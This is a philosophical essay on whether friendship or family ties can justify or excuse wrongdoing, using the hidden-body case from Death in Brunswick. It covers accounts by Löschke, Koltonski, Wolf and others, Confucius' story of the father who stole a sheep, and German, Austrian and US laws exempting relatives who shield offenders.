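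In Carl's case, this argument is better than the complaint that Dave neglects his friend's moral education. Carl wants to hide the body because he is too frightened to think, and a calmer friend might see that the plan is bad for him. He could end up on trial for murder, and even if nobody finds out, he has to live with the secret. But if no jury would have believed Carl, hiding the body may well have been his best chance. A moralist would then have to say that getting away with it would still be bad for him because it would make him a worse man, yet plenty of people seem to live comfortably with worse things on their conscience. Elder does not need the moralist's claim. She concludes that the best friends must be good people, but allows that even their friendships will occasionally clash with other moral concerns, and Dave's night at the cemetery could be one of those occasions.

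### Friends who are bad people

If friendship leads people into wrongdoing, perhaps they should choose their friends more carefully. Elder gives them a reason to, arguing that thoroughly bad people can't be friends of the best sort. Isserow (2018), in *On having bad persons as friends*, thinks they can still be genuine friends. The heroines of *Thelma and Louise* shoot people, lock others in car boots and commit armed robbery for each other's sake, and they are clearly friends. Bad people can also be kind to a chosen few. Cocking and Kennett mention Heinrich Himmler, whose family and friends had no reason to fear that he was plotting to kill them.

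Elder can accept most of this, because she does not assume that bad people mistreat their friends. She and Isserow disagree mainly about whether damage to a friend's character makes a friendship worse as a friendship. Anyone who doubts that vice harms the person who has it will side with Isserow here.

Even so, most people feel that something is wrong with befriending, say, a committed racist. Isserow rejects three natural explanations. The first is that the racist doesn't deserve a friend's kindness. But we often forgive friends who don't deserve it, and we wouldn't want a friend whose sympathy depended on whether we deserved it. The second is that his friend shares responsibility for what he does. But then anyone whose friend orders veal would share responsibility for the harm to calves, and we could all become better people by befriending philanthropists. The third is that his friend takes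 a foolish risk, since he may turn on her. That would make her mistake one of imprudence, like a diabetic's befriending the owner of a sweet shop, when it is plainly a moral mistake. It doesn't help to say that the risk is a moral one because he might ask her to help hide a body. Anyone's friend might ask that, and Isserow thinks that being willing to run this risk is close to being part of what friendship is.

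Isserow's own answer concerns the priorities of the person who chooses the friend. It is fine to like friends in spite of their small faults. But someone who likes a man in spite of his vehement racism treats a grave vice as a minor fault, like failing to recycle, that good company can make up for, and may also be indifferent to the people he despises. Isserow concludes that we can more easily criticise people for how they choose their friends than for how they treat them afterwards.

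Mason, in *What's Bad about Friendship with Bad People?*, gives a different explanation. Close friends take each other's outlook seriously. If your friend loves opera, you have some reason to go to one, and if you hate it you should at least wonder what you missed. If your friend thinks women don't deserve respect, you would have to treat that as a possibility too, and Mason thinks even considering it is a moral failing, whether or not you end up rejecting it. Her account has an advantage over Isserow's, which relies on our choosing our friends. People also choose to stay close to a grown-up son who has turned out badly, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. Mason can explain why, because a parent can love a son without treating his opinions as those of an equal.

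But her account seems to require too much of friends. A woman might take her oldest friend's advice on everything from books to marriage and still dismiss his views on immigrants outright. Mason replies that serious moral flaws are too central to a person for his friends to set them aside like this. That is convincing if a man's contempt affects everything he does, but less so if he voices his worst opinions only twice a year at dinner. Wagner (2023), in *Hello darkness my old friend*, finds neither explanation successful and argues that such friendships are not necessarily wrong. Brennan, in *Friendship and Blackballing for Bad Beliefs*, considers many proposals for which beliefs should disqualify someone from friendship and rejects them all. There can still be clear cases, as there are with any vague threshold. Hua, in *Is it wrong to be good friends with a bad person?*, holds that cutting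 immoral people out of our lives isn't always the best option. Mason could agree, because she claims only that there is something bad about these friendships. She adds that a person can end one without abandoning the friend, by still caring about him in another way, as a mentor might.

None of this counts against Dave's choice of friend. Isserow is writing about people with serious vices such as cruelty who also hold and act on attitudes like racism, and Mason about unrepentant racists and misogynists. Carl is vain and drinks too much, and Elder says that someone a little vain may still be quite a good friend. So Cocking and Kennett seem right that the danger arises in ordinary friendships, and better judgment about people would not have saved Dave from it. If he did wrong, he did it that night and in the lies that followed. Isserow's remark about where criticism belongs is also hard to apply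 here, because the widow's complaint is about how Dave treated her, and she would have it however well he had chosen his friends.

### Whether Dave has a moral duty to help

If Dave is a good friend who acts wrongly, it is not obvious what kind of reason he has for helping. In a 2016 essay on the reasons of love, Michael Smith reads the case as a conflict between moral and non-moral reasons. Dave has moral reasons not to hide the body, and his love for Carl gives him a non-moral reason to do it. This explains why it can seem true both that he ought to help, as a friend, and that he ought not to, but it doesn't settle what he ought to do in the end. If moral reasons always take priority, he should have refused. If they don't, it can be sensible to do something wrong.

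Löschke argues that Dave has an unqualified moral duty to help. He prefers this reading to three earlier ones: that Dave simply does wrong, that he does wrong but acts as a good friend, and Koltonski's, on which Dave should leave the decision to Carl. If Löschke is right, friendship has turned an impermissible act into a required one, which is the most disputed kind of deontic change. He grants that he has no decisive argument, but offers several considerations in support.

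The broadest objection is that Cocking and Kennett's view makes it a matter of luck that friendship and morality usually agree. If friendship has demands of its own, nothing stops them from conflicting with moral demands everywhere. But the agreement isn't pure luck, since most of what friends want from each other is harmless. And a conflict between two moral duties would be no easier for Dave or the widow than a conflict between a moral duty and a non-moral one.

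Löschke then notes that Dave presumably feels morally obligated to help Carl, and that night feels torn between two obligations. If he refused and Carl went to jail, Dave would feel guilty and ashamed, and Carl would resent him. We typically have these reactions when someone breaks a moral duty.

Such feelings also arise when people break other ties. A police officer who reports a colleague for beating a suspect may feel like a traitor for years, and the rest of the station may never speak to him again, but he had no moral duty to keep quiet. Löschke could answer that the officer's guilt is misplaced and that Dave's would not be, because the colleague did something terrible while Carl had an accident. That distinction is fair, but to judge which guilt is deserved, we must already have a view about whether Dave owed Carl the help, so we can't infer that he did from the guilt alone.

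Even if Dave would deserve to feel guilty for refusing, that does not show that refusing would have been wrong. Johnson's Janik, who kills a bystander to save 10,001 people, does what he ought to and should still feel remorse. Dave might likewise have had a real duty to Carl and been right to break it. And if his guilt at refusing is evidence that he should have helped, the guilt he would presumably feel when the widow asked whether he had seen her husband is evidence that he should not have. These feelings support Löschke's description of the case as a dilemma between two moral claims much better than they support his verdict.

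He also notes that Dave's obligation concerns someone's welfare, namely Carl's, which many philosophers consider typical of moral obligations. Cocking and Kennett would dispute this. They think a friend's special reasons come from her receptivity to the other's direction more than from any moral concern for his welfare. The film partly supports them, since Dave changes his mind when Carl begs, not because he has worked out what is best for Carl. Besides, the reasons against helping also concern welfare, that of the widow and her son.

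The other feature is that the obligation does not depend on what Dave wants, since he is very reluctant to help and must do it anyway. But Dave is reluctant to do the job, not to help Carl. He wants Carl to be all right, and someone who thinks that reasons of love depend on desires can say that this desire gives him his reason. Drake's *Love, Reasons, and Desire* (2020) defends such a theory, including against an objection based on how these reasons feel to the people who have them. To test Löschke's claim, we would need a Dave who no longer cared what happened to Carl. Some will think that he would still owe Carl something after all those years, but it is much less clear that he would owe him help with the body, or that the two would still be friends.

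It may not matter much whether the reason is moral. Jeske (2008), in *Friendship and the Grounds of Reasons*, agrees that friends feel they have an obligation, but she thinks that sorting reasons into moral and non-moral ones leads us to favour the ones we call moral. If she is right, Smith and Löschke are partly arguing about a label. What matters to Dave is how strong Carl's claim on him is compared with the claims of the people he would have to wrong.

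Dave also does several things, and some may be justified even if others are not. He gets out of bed against June's wishes, hides the body, and later lies to the family. It is hard to deny that he owed it to Carl to come, and Carl could fairly have resented him for staying at home. Hiding the body wrongs people outside the friendship, and it nearly commits Dave to lying later, since by then the truth could send both men to jail. Löschke's considerations support a duty to come when Carl rings, but they give much less support to a duty to lie to the widow when she asks where her husband is.

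## Letting the friend decide whether to hide the body

Löschke thinks Dave's duty is to protect Carl from harm. Koltonski thinks that a friend in something like Dave's position can have a different duty, to let his friend decide what the two of them do. His first example is two women preparing for an audition.

Neelam is auditioning for the part of Blanche DuBois in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, which could be her big break, and worries that nobody will be free to help her rehearse. Subrena, an acquaintance, promises to help at the weekend if Neelam needs it. That weekend, Neelam rings to say she does. Subrena doubts it, because Neelam has been preparing for weeks and knows the part very well, and more practice might only make her overprepared. Subrena plainly ought to help anyway, because she promised to act on Neelam's judgment about whether Neelam needed her. She did not promise to rehearse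 regardless, since if Neelam had chosen to manage alone, Subrena would have kept her word by being available. Nor did she promise to help only if she herself thought it necessary, which would have given Neelam little to rely on.

Clara is up for the same part and calls her good friend Rosa with the same request. Rosa has the same doubts and finds running lines dull, but she has no plans for the weekend and has promised nothing. Koltonski thinks Rosa ought to help too, for the same reason as Subrena. Clara gets to decide whether she needs Rosa, and their friendship gives Rosa the duty that Subrena took on by promising.

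### Why Rosa should act on Clara's judgment

A simpler explanation of why Rosa should help is that refusing would hurt Clara, so perhaps Rosa should humour her. Koltonski replies that we humour people when we think they are being unreasonable and can't be persuaded, whereas Clara may be mistaken but is not unreasonable.

A better rival explanation is that Clara has an interest in making her own choices about her career, and that this interest outweighs the small risk of overpreparing. Rosa would then be helping because it is best for Clara overall. Koltonski objects that Clara has already weighed the benefits of more practice against the risks. If Rosa weighs them again herself, and helps only because Clara's wish to be in control tips the balance, she treats Clara's opinion as a need to satisfy and ignores it as a judgment. Koltonski is describing what justifies Rosa in helping Clara run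 lines, and Rosa needn't have any of it in mind when she helps.

Koltonski's justification rests on what it is to care about a friend who runs her own life. He builds on Kyla Ebels-Duggan's view that we share the aims of the people we love. If your brother sets out to write a novel, you share his aim by staying away on the afternoons when he writes and by reading his drafts, but you don't write the book for him. Ebels-Duggan thinks that a loved one's choice of an aim gives you reason to pursue it with them, unless you judge the aim to be impermissible, in which case you must rely on your own judgment. Koltonski adds that friends can have authority over how to pursue a permissible aim. Deciding how to prepare for an audition partly means deciding how much the audition matters compared with everything else, which is for Clara to decide.

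He calls what Rosa does practical deference. Clara's judgment gives her a "presumptively conclusive reason" to help, meaning one that normally settles the matter and rules out acting on her own view. Rosa is not deferring as she would to a doctor, because she does not think Clara knows better and still believes the extra practice is a mistake. The philosophical debate about moral deference is mostly about belief. According to Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, the main question is whether there is anything wrong with believing moral claims purely because somebody else has vouched for them, and the best-known worry is that people who do so won't understand why the claims are true. That worry hardly applies to someone who defers only in what she does, whose problem is that she has to act against a view she understands.

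But Subrena gave up her right to decide, while Rosa just finds that she has lost hers. Koltonski answers that the arrangement is mutual. Clara cares about Rosa's aims and would defer to her in similar situations, so Rosa can give up a weekend without endangering her own plans. If Clara never deferred in return, Rosa would have reason to doubt whether she ought to defer.

Koltonski thinks the duty is plausibly a moral one, even though nobody has to have friends, because it holds whatever we happen to feel. Rosa's duties to Clara don't lapse when Rosa is grumpy, or even when she privately stops caring. They last until she lets Clara know that things have changed, which she may do just by drifting away. This helps with a case Löschke's argument left open, in which Dave no longer cares what happens to Carl. On Koltonski's view, Dave would still owe Carl what friends owe each other until he made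 the change known.

### Two conditions

Friends do not have to defer to each other about everything. Koltonski sets two conditions for a disagreement about what the friends should do together:

- The end at stake belongs in the first place to one of them, so she has a particular interest in deciding, and the other does not.
- Her judgment is reasonable, in the sense that flaws in her deliberation do not explain the disagreement, even in part.

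Clara meets both conditions. She would not meet the first if she and Rosa were choosing a holiday together, because the holiday would be as much Rosa's as hers. She would not meet the second if she wanted help only because panic had made her forget that she already knew her lines.

Neither condition requires Clara to be right. Koltonski thinks this is also true when the friends disagree about morality, which is how he extends his argument from the rehearsal to hiding a body.

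### The altered case

He changes the story of *Death in Brunswick* and gives Carl much better reasons to fear jail. The local police are corrupt and often work with the drug gang whose men beat up Mustapha, so they are certain to ignore Carl's account, and a court will quite probably convict him of a crime he didn't commit. Guards and inmates in the local prison are violent, and its medical care is so poor that Carl, who is slight and has diabetes and a heart condition, could die there early.

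But Mustapha was a devoted husband and father, and hiding his body would harm his wife and son as it does in the film.

Carl needs Dave's help either to call the police or to hide the body. He has no phone and the club's is out of order, so he would have to use Dave's to call the police. To hide the body, he needs Dave to unlock the cemetery and find a grave that workers will fill in the next morning.

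Koltonski wants a case hard enough that two people could think it through responsibly and still reach opposite conclusions, and he asks any reader who finds it easy to add realistic details until it is hard. In his cover-up version, Carl thinks hiding the body is permissible and wants to do it, while Dave thinks it is forbidden and wants to call the police. In his police version, their positions are reversed, so Carl wants to call the police and Dave wants to hide the body.

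Koltonski's argument depends on the version in which Carl wants to call the police. If Dave gives way in the cover-up version, one can say, with Cocking and Kennett, that concern for Carl's good has led a loyal friend into wrongdoing. That explanation fails in the police version, because the call will probably ruin Carl's life. Yet it seems that Dave ought to hand over his phone. If he insisted on hiding the body for Carl's sake, he would be acting paternalistically, and if he insisted for the sake of his own conscience, he would be holding himself apart from Carl in a way that friends don't. Either way, he would be denying Carl a decision that will shape Carl's life. Koltonski concludes that Dave must defer. Since this duty holds whatever Carl decides, as long as his judgment is reasonable, Dave must defer in the cover-up version too.

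The police version does show that friends owe each other more than benefits, and the case of the unfaithful husband who would rather confess suggests the same. Koltonski's later chapter *Friendship and Practical Reason* (2022) argues more generally that some reasons of friendship can take priority over reasons to benefit a friend. Anyone who explains duties to friends only by saying that friendship strengthens our reasons to promote their welfare will have trouble explaining the police version.

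### From the phone to the grave

The step from the police version to the cover-up version is much less secure. When Carl wants to call the police, Dave thinks him unwise and too hard on himself, but he doesn't think calling them is wrong, so he can defer to Carl without going against his conscience. In the cover-up version, deferring means doing something he believes is forbidden. Carl can have the last word on whether to make a sacrifice without also deciding whether Dave should join in what Dave considers a wrong.

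It is also unclear how much friendship matters in the police version. Suppose the only phone belongs to a taxi driver who has never met Carl and thinks Carl would be mad to turn himself in. The driver, like Dave, ought to lend it. Koltonski says that strangers who reasonably disagree need only acknowledge each other's views before acting on their own views, but a stranger who withheld the phone for Carl's own good would be just as paternalistic as Dave. Refusing would be worse coming from a friend, as the Modifying View would lead us to expect, but it would be wrong from either of them.

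Koltonski considers an objection close to this one. If Carl is wrong to want to call the police, he suffers for it himself, but if he is wrong to want to hide the body, an innocent family suffers. So perhaps Dave should defer only when Carl himself would suffer from the mistake. Koltonski replies that a responsible person already considers what will happen if he is wrong. If Carl's judgment is reasonable, he has allowed for that risk, and Dave can't count it again to settle their disagreement.

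This reply defends Carl against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't settle what Dave should do. Koltonski himself insists that once the two have reached a reasonable disagreement, Dave faces a new moral question, and it is hard to see why Dave should ignore the danger to the family in answering it. You might help a friend invest his own savings in a business you have doubts about, but refuse to help him invest his sister's, even if he has thought equally hard about both.

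The other objection Koltonski discusses is that a friend should help only with the admirable choice, which is to let the police arrest him and spare a grieving family, and not with the cowardly choice of hiding the body to spare himself. Koltonski accepts that Carl may be a coward, but replies that acting admirably is only one of Carl's aims, and that he may reasonably rank it below going to college or starting a family. That is a good answer if hiding the body is permissible. But the argument is also meant to cover the possibility that it isn't, and in that case Carl's plans for college don't justify the cover-up.

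### Wrong for Carl, required for Dave

If Carl's judgment is reasonable but mistaken, and hiding the body is wrong, Koltonski holds that Dave still has a duty to help and does no grave wrong by helping. He means that Dave is justified, not merely excused. Carl is responsible for the cover-up, and he must answer both for the decision and for how he used Dave's friendship.

If that is right, friendship has changed Dave's help from impermissible to required, since a stranger who helped hide the body while believing it wrong would have no such justification. But the friendship doesn't weaken the widow's claim to know what happened or make Carl's freedom more valuable. Koltonski says that it shouldn't enter into the question of whether hiding the body is right. It matters only once the two have failed to agree and Dave has to ask which of them should decide. So if it was wrong for Carl to hide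 the body before Dave arrived, it still is.

The change is also limited to close calls. On Koltonski's account, friendship cannot require help with something that nobody could reasonably think permissible, so it cannot require helping to cover up a premeditated murder. A murderer who wants help to escape arrest has no reasonable moral judgment for his friend to defer to. Koltonski's own explanation is that friends care about each other, and a man who tries to make his friend an accomplice to a murder isn't showing him that care.

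Some cases fall between the murder and the altered case. In a footnote, Koltonski mentions one he calls morally ambiguous, a storyline in the television series *Friday Night Lights*. Friends hide a body after a killing that was arguably justified, although their fear of wrongful imprisonment may be unreasonable. His second condition seems to count against a duty to help there, since an unreasonable fear is a flaw in someone's reasoning even if the rest of it is sensible.

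The film is probably another such case, because Carl only pleads his fear of jail and never claims that hiding the body is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on friendship summarises Koltonski as saying that you should make sure your friend is deliberating properly about the moral question and only then defer. Dave gives way without doing this, so practical deference to a reasonable moral judgment isn't what justifies him.

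Even in the altered case, Dave has to decide whether Carl's judgment is reasonable, and Koltonski admits that Dave may get this wrong. Koltonski cites Sarah Stroud's claim that friendship makes us partial in what we believe as well as in what we feel and do. If she is right, Dave is likely to find Carl's reasoning sounder than it is, and a condition meant to keep friends out of serious wrongdoing depends on the judgment of someone biased in Carl's favor.

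### The widow's say

Koltonski allows Dave to act on his own judgment if Dave has enough at stake. If calling the police would probably make them think Dave was an accomplice, he doesn't have to hand over his phone, and Carl could feel disappointed but not betrayed.

The same allowance ought to apply to hiding the body, which could also send Dave to prison. Koltonski avoids the problem by stipulating that nobody will discover Mustapha's death. But another of his footnotes mentions a cemetery burial in the series *Broadchurch* that works well until one of the people involved confesses to the police. This argument needs Carl to have thought carefully about the widow, and someone who has done that is rather likely to confess one day. In a realistic case, then, Dave would have enough at stake to decide for himself, and he would seldom have a duty to help with the body.

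The widow and her son have more to lose than Dave does, and they aren't there to argue. The first condition compares only the two friends' interests in deciding. Koltonski protects outsiders by requiring Carl to take their interests seriously for his judgment to be reasonable, and by requiring Dave to have good grounds to trust that Carl is committed to acting morally. He thinks Dave could then justify himself even to the widow, because she has loved people too and so must admit that close friends have duties to each other.

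She could admit this and still object. Friendship may give Carl a say over how Dave spends his evening, but it doesn't obviously give him a say, through Dave, over whether she ever learns that her husband is dead. If Dave may follow his own judgment because of the risk to himself, it is odd that he may not also do so because of the harm to her.

Koltonski's best available answer is that Dave can't stay out of it. If he refuses to open the cemetery, either Carl calls the police or someone finds the body in the morning, and in both cases Carl probably goes to prison. By refusing, Dave decides Carl's future on the basis of a moral opinion that a reasonable person could reject. This is a serious point, and many people would be reluctant to blame Dave if he gave in. But it shows only that Dave will affect someone's life badly whatever he does. If he honestly believes that the family would suffer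 the greater wrong, he has at least as much reason to act on his own belief as on Carl's.

### What Dave would regret

Löschke's objection appeals to Dave's regret. Suppose Dave refuses to help, Carl goes to jail, and Dave regrets what he did. Löschke thinks Dave would regret not having helped Carl, rather than not having deferred to Carl's judgment, and takes this as a sign that what Dave owed him was help.

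He is probably right about what Dave would say to himself, but people seldom describe their regrets in terms of the principle they broke. If Subrena had stayed at home and Neelam had lost the part, Subrena would have thought that she should have gone round and rehearsed, although strictly speaking she had promised to act on Neelam's judgment. In the cover-up version, deferring to Carl means helping him with the body, so when Dave regrets not helping, he can also be regretting that he didn't defer.

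The police version separates help from deference. Suppose that Dave hides the body over Carl's protests instead of calling the police. Carl stays out of prison but can't forgive him. Dave has done what he thought was best for Carl, so if he regrets how he treated Carl, it will be because he overrode him. In that case, Löschke's test favours Koltonski. Friends may well owe each other both help and deference. If so, a Dave who refused to hide the body when Carl wanted him to would have failed in both, and we couldn't tell from his regret which failure mattered more.

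## Hiding a relative from the police

Löschke and Koltonski both argue that Dave does nothing wrong, all things considered, when he helps Carl with the body. A simpler explanation of why people hesitate to condemn him is that the friendship gives him an excuse but doesn't make helping Carl any less wrong than helping a stranger. If that holds for all the disputed cases, friendship never makes a wrong act permissible, and people who think it does have wrongly concluded from their own sympathy that the act is permissible.

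The explanation is most attractive where the tie is closest. Suppose a young man robs a shop, breaks the owner's arm, and turns up at his mother's house. She hides him in the attic and tells the police she hasn't seen him for weeks. Hardly anyone would want her imprisoned for this, but it is much less clear that she did the right thing.

### What an excuse leaves standing

If the mother has a justification, the shopkeeper cannot tell her that she should have acted otherwise, though she may still owe him something, as Johnson thinks Janik owes something to the bystander he kills. If she only has an excuse, she wronged the shopkeeper and he can tell her that she should have acted otherwise, but the excuse affects how angry he may fairly be with her.

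Whether the mother's act is justified or only excused also matters to the neighbour who offers his van to get the son out of town. Criminal lawyers usually hold that a justification extends to helpers, because there is nothing wrong with helping someone do what is right. An excuse covers only the person who has it, so the mother's terror does not excuse the neighbour. Similarly, other people may stop an excused act but ought not to stop a justified one.

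These tests are less useful here than they look. A justification that depended on being the boy's mother would not extend to the neighbour, just as an excuse would not. And if she may hide him because he is her son, the shopkeeper's daughter may presumably hunt for him because the shopkeeper is her father. Two people can act permissibly against each other, as opponents in a lawsuit do. So someone who believes in agent-relative permissions can agree that the neighbour must not help and that others may interfere, and still deny that the mother acts wrongly.

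Suppose that before she opens the door, she whispers to her sister, "Should I tell them?" An excuse doesn't help answer this question, because the fact that people would forgive a lie is not a reason to tell it. Anyone who thinks that hiding the boy is wrong but excusable has to say yes. Many people who first say "you couldn't blame her" would not say yes, so they believe she has something stronger than an excuse.

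Fear and shock are enough to explain why a mother hides her son on the first night, but they explain much less if she keeps him in the attic for three months, does his washing and saves up for a false passport. Someone who still sympathises with her by then may think that nobody can fairly expect a mother to hand over her son, however calm she is. That is still an excuse, but it rests on what we can demand of people, not on panic.

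The excuse account is harder to defend in the case of a mother who waits until her son is asleep and then rings the police. On that account she has done right and a mother who hides her son has done wrong, yet many people would find the one who rings the police chilling. A defender can reply that the phone call makes us doubt her love, which is a judgment about her and not about the act. Few would think she had failed her son if she woke him, told him what she was going to do, and went with him to the station. This is a good reply, and it suggests that people care about how a mother gives up her son at least as much as about whether she does.

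### Susan Wolf's mother

Susan Wolf describes a much harder version of this choice in "Morality and Partiality" (1992). A woman must decide whether to hide her son from the police after he commits a crime. He will suffer terribly if they catch him, but an innocent man will go to prison for the crime if they don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern moral philosophers often treat impartiality as a requirement of morality. In *The Personal Bond*, Hugh LaFollette gives the example of a teacher, who may give one student a higher mark than another for better work but not for being pretty or being called Molly. Personal relationships are partial, so they seem bound to conflict with this requirement. Wolf thinks the conflict is usually mild. On the moderate view she favours, morality requires us to recognise that all people matter equally, but parents may still feed, house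 and favour their own children. She treats it as obvious that they may not let an innocent man go to prison in a child's place.

Wolf doubts that this settles what the woman should do. A mother's life and her sense of who she is may be so bound up with her son's life that she can see clearly what morality requires and still wonder whether to do it. Wolf concludes that morality's authority has limits, and that someone who decides against it in such a situation need not be irrational or have misunderstood anything.

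The woman's position differs from the other two because she neither says that hiding her son is morally acceptable nor pleads that she couldn't help it. She could tell the innocent man that she is wronging him and still intend to continue. Michael Smith also reads Dave's case as a conflict between a moral reason and a non-moral one, but he left open which should take priority, while Wolf is willing to say that morality is sometimes not guaranteed to take priority.

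Philosophers who tie wrongness closely to blame will doubt that it can be wrong for the mother in Wolf's example to hide her son if she has good enough reason to do so. Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that to blame someone is to imply that she had conclusive reason to act differently. Douglas Portmore argues similarly in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) that nobody deserves blame for doing what she had good enough reason to do. If they are right and the mother does have good enough reason, she doesn't deserve blame. But then it is hard to see what we mean by calling the act wrong, since she acts freely and knows what she is doing. Wolf would have to say either that the act is permissible or that the mother's reasons are not good enough.

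She can resist by denying that blame carries this implication. The innocent man resents the mother for sacrificing him, not for misjudging what was best from her point of view. This is a plausible description of resentment, but it leaves morality with less authority over us than most people suppose, since the mother can accept his complaint and act no differently.

Another worry is that if a deep enough attachment can make it reasonable to do wrong, a gangster could use the same argument to defend wrongs he does for his gang, and a fanatic wrongs he does for his cause. Wolf might answer that only attachments to something worth loving count, and that a son is worth loving even when he has done something dreadful. This rules out attachments to some causes, but probably not the gangster's attachment, since he may sincerely love his fellow gang members.

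A partialist can object that Wolf did not need to go outside morality to take account of the woman's love. If duties to children are moral duties, as Lazar and Löschke think, her love already counts morally. The objection makes little difference in this case, because few partialists would let an innocent man go to prison. If no innocent man were at risk, and hiding the son only spared him a punishment he deserves, the partialist would have a much better case that morality permits it. The shopkeeper would still be wronged, but he would lose far less than an innocent man sent to prison.

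Wolf's argument is also harder to extend to friends than it seems. It depends on how far one person's life is bound up with another's, and most people could lose a good friend to prison and still recognise their own lives. The argument would work equally well for the few friendships as deep as a mother's love, but it would still imply that hiding the friend is wrong.

### The son who testified about a sheep

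In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings and conversations, Confucius did not regard a similar act as a fault. The governor of She proudly told him about an upright man in his district, Gong, who had testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that upright people where he came from behaved differently. Fathers and sons there did not disclose each other's wrongdoing, and "uprightness lies in it", as *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep* (Huang 2017) translates the phrase. Scholars have argued for centuries about what this passage (13.18) means.

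Much depends on how the verb is translated. In James Legge's older version, which the blog post *Filial Piety, Fathers & Sons Revisited* prints beside the Chinese, the father "conceals the misconduct of the son". Concealing could include hiding the sheep, while not disclosing could mean only staying at home when the governor asks for witnesses. The mother who lies to the police at her door does much more than not disclose. A translation on a Korea University course page says that a father "may" cover up for his son, which makes the concealment optional. Legge's wording describes what upright people do, and a reader could easily take it as a requirement.

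Huang thinks the son keeps quiet so that he can reform his father. A father will stop listening to a son who testifies against him, but a son who stays silent can still remonstrate with him and correct him. The silence is then for the father's good, and if the son succeeds, the owner may well get his sheep back. This justifies the silence, though less so if the father laughs at his son and steals another sheep. By the same reasoning, Wolf's mother could keep her son in the house for a night to persuade him to give himself up, but she could not keep him there while the other man went to trial. The reasoning also extends to friends, who can often persuade each other when the police can't.

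Yang (2024), in *Reframing the issue in 13.18 of the analects of Confucius*, reads Confucius as recommending a sensible way for a state to balance the interests it seeks to protect, and groups the passage with the privileges that courts give to families in criminal trials. A state has an interest in catching sheep thieves, but also in having families whose members can trust each other. On this reading, Confucius tells a governor what to ask of sons but leaves open whether a son who keeps quiet has treated the sheep's owner fairly. The difficulty is that Confucius says the uprightness is in the concealment itself, which sounds like praise for the people who do it.

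What Confucius is praising depends on the meaning of the word for "upright". Sun (2023), in *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects*, distinguishes a psychological sense from a moral one. In the psychological sense, an upright person acts directly on his feelings. A son who covers for his father is then upright because he isn't pretending, while Gong, who betrayed a father he presumably loved, is not. Someone can be upright in this sense and still do wrong, so this reading is compatible with the excuse account. On the moral reading, the son acts well, so there is nothing to excuse.

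Sun sorts the arguments for Confucius's side into five types and finds two especially noteworthy, one from goodness and one from social utility. The first draws on a disciple's statement early in the *Analects* that respect for parents and elder brothers is the root of goodness, so a man who turns on his father damages the source of his concern for anyone else. Neither argument extends easily to friends, since the disciple doesn't describe friendship as a root of goodness and a state depends on it less visibly than on families. Critics of the passage reply that family loyalty also harms societies, and some blame the teaching for a tolerance of corruption.

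### Relatives and close persons in the law

Governments have had to decide how to treat people like the mother and the thief's son. Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998, as amended to late 2021) contains both a justification and an excuse for people who break the law to avert a danger, and the two differ in scope.

Under section 34, the justification, someone who breaks the law to avert a present danger does not act unlawfully if there was no other way, the act was an adequate means, and the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she harms. The danger can be to herself or "another", so the section treats a sister and a passer-by alike. Section 35, the excuse, covers only dangers to life, limb or liberty that threaten the person who acts or "a relative or close person". The act remains unlawful, but she acts without guilt. The interest she protects need not outweigh the one she harms.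 She has no excuse if she could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it.

Suppose that after a shipwreck a man pushes a stranger off a floating plank so that his best friend can have it. Section 34 doesn't justify this, because one life does not substantially outweigh another. Section 35 can excuse it, since a best friend can be a close person, but it wouldn't if he had done it for someone he had just met. Section 32 allows necessary defence of oneself or another against any unlawful attack, so the stranger may fight to stay on the plank and a third swimmer may help him. Friendship can therefore remove the man's guilt without making his act lawful, and on the excuse account it plays the same role in morality.

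Section 35 would probably not help the mother. A robber's arrest threatens his liberty, but people are generally expected to put up with lawful punishment, whether their own or a family member's. A friend in the position of Koltonski's Dave, who foresees a wrongful conviction and an early death in prison, would have a stronger claim under Section 35.

Section 258 protects the mother better. It makes obstructing someone's punishment an offence, with up to five years in prison, but subsection 6 exempts anyone who does it for the benefit of a relative. The exam outline in *Vorlesung Strafrecht Besonderer Teil* (Hefendehl 2018), a set of criminal law lectures at Freiburg, places this exemption after unlawfulness and guilt, as a personal ground for not punishing rather than a justification or an excuse. So the mother has acted unlawfully and is guilty, but she is not punished. The exemption doesn't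 cover the neighbour with the van, because under section 28 a personal characteristic that rules out punishment helps only the person who has it.

Subsection 6 does not cover friends. Section 11 defines relatives as people related in the direct line by blood or marriage, spouses, life partners, fiancés, siblings, the spouses of siblings, the siblings of spouses, and foster parents and children. Most of these ties still count after the marriage that created them ends. A German can therefore hide his ex-wife's brother without being punished, even if he dislikes him, but he can't do the same for a cousin or a friend he has had since he was six.

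The exemption is narrow in another way. Section 257 separately punishes helping an offender to keep the benefits of his crime, and according to Ransiek, in a commentary on German law, the prevailing view is that the exemption for relatives does not extend to it. On that view, a son who hid his father from the police would be exempt, but he could be punished for helping his father keep a stolen sheep like the one in the governor of She's story.

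Austrian law is similar. Under section 299 of its criminal code, anyone who shields a relative from prosecution goes unpunished (*§ 299 StGB Begünstigung*, on the Austrian legal database JUSLINE, as of July 2025). A decision on JUSLINE concerns a woman who made statements to the police in March 2020 to protect a partner who had injured her. They had been together for about ten weeks. The judges found a legal error in her conviction, because Austrian law treats people who live together as partners as relatives. The exemption would not have covered a friend, even one she had known for forty years.

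In the United States, the law on hiding a relative from the police depends on which government wants the fugitive. North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 14-259* makes it a crime to hide, feed or clothe certain fugitives, but exempts the fugitive's parents, siblings, spouse and children. A grandmother is not exempt, even if she raised the fugitive, and she commits a felony if she feeds him when he is an escaped felon. Florida and thirteen other states exempt family members, according to a Florida law firm's page, *Harboring a Fugitive from Justice*. The federal offence, in GovInfo's *Concealing person from arrest*, applies to anyone who knowingly hides a person wanted on a federal warrant, and its text makes no exception for relatives. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the warrant is for a felony.

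### Why an exemption is not a permission

Lawmakers can have good reasons to spare the mother without thinking that she did right. They may think it unfair to punish her for something most parents would do, or pointless, since a fine is unlikely to deter a woman prepared to lose her savings and her sleep for her son. The German code places the exemption for relatives directly after a rule sparing people who obstruct justice to escape punishment themselves. Nobody thinks that a robber does right by covering his tracks. The state exempts him because it no longer expects him to do otherwise, and it seems to exempt his mother for much the same reason.

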